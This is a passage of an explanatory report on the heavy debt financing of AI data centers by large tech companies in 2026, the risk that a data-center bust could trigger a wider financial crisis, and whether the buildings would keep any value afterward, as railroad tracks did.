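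Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle raised nearly $302 billion by selling shares and bonds from January 1 to July 22, 2026, according to Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026). Goldman Sachs counted $489 billion of AI-related bonds and loans worldwide by late July, compared with $322 billion in all of 2025. These totals don't count toward GDP, and companies may use borrowed money to repay old debts, buy imported chips or pay for buildings that won't go up until 2027. But the totals suggest that the companies planned to keep investing heavily.

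Some investors had started to worry, and the price of insurance against a default by Oracle had risen. The Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* reported that the largest data-center companies might have $1.65 trillion in obligations that do not appear on their balance sheets. The economics blogger Noah Smith had warned a year earlier that a data-center bust could set off a financial crisis if a single industry relied on so much debt. Such a crisis could do far more damage than the loss of the investment, because banks and other lenders that lose money on data centers may stop lending to everyone else.

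Investment bubbles sometimes leave behind something useful, according to KUOW's program on their history. Railroad companies went bankrupt in the nineteenth century, but their tracks carried trains for generations afterward. Kedrosky doubts that AI will leave as much, because data centers need new hardware so often. The buildings and power connections would last, but someone who bought a bankrupt data center cheaply might soon have to replace the chips, the most expensive part.
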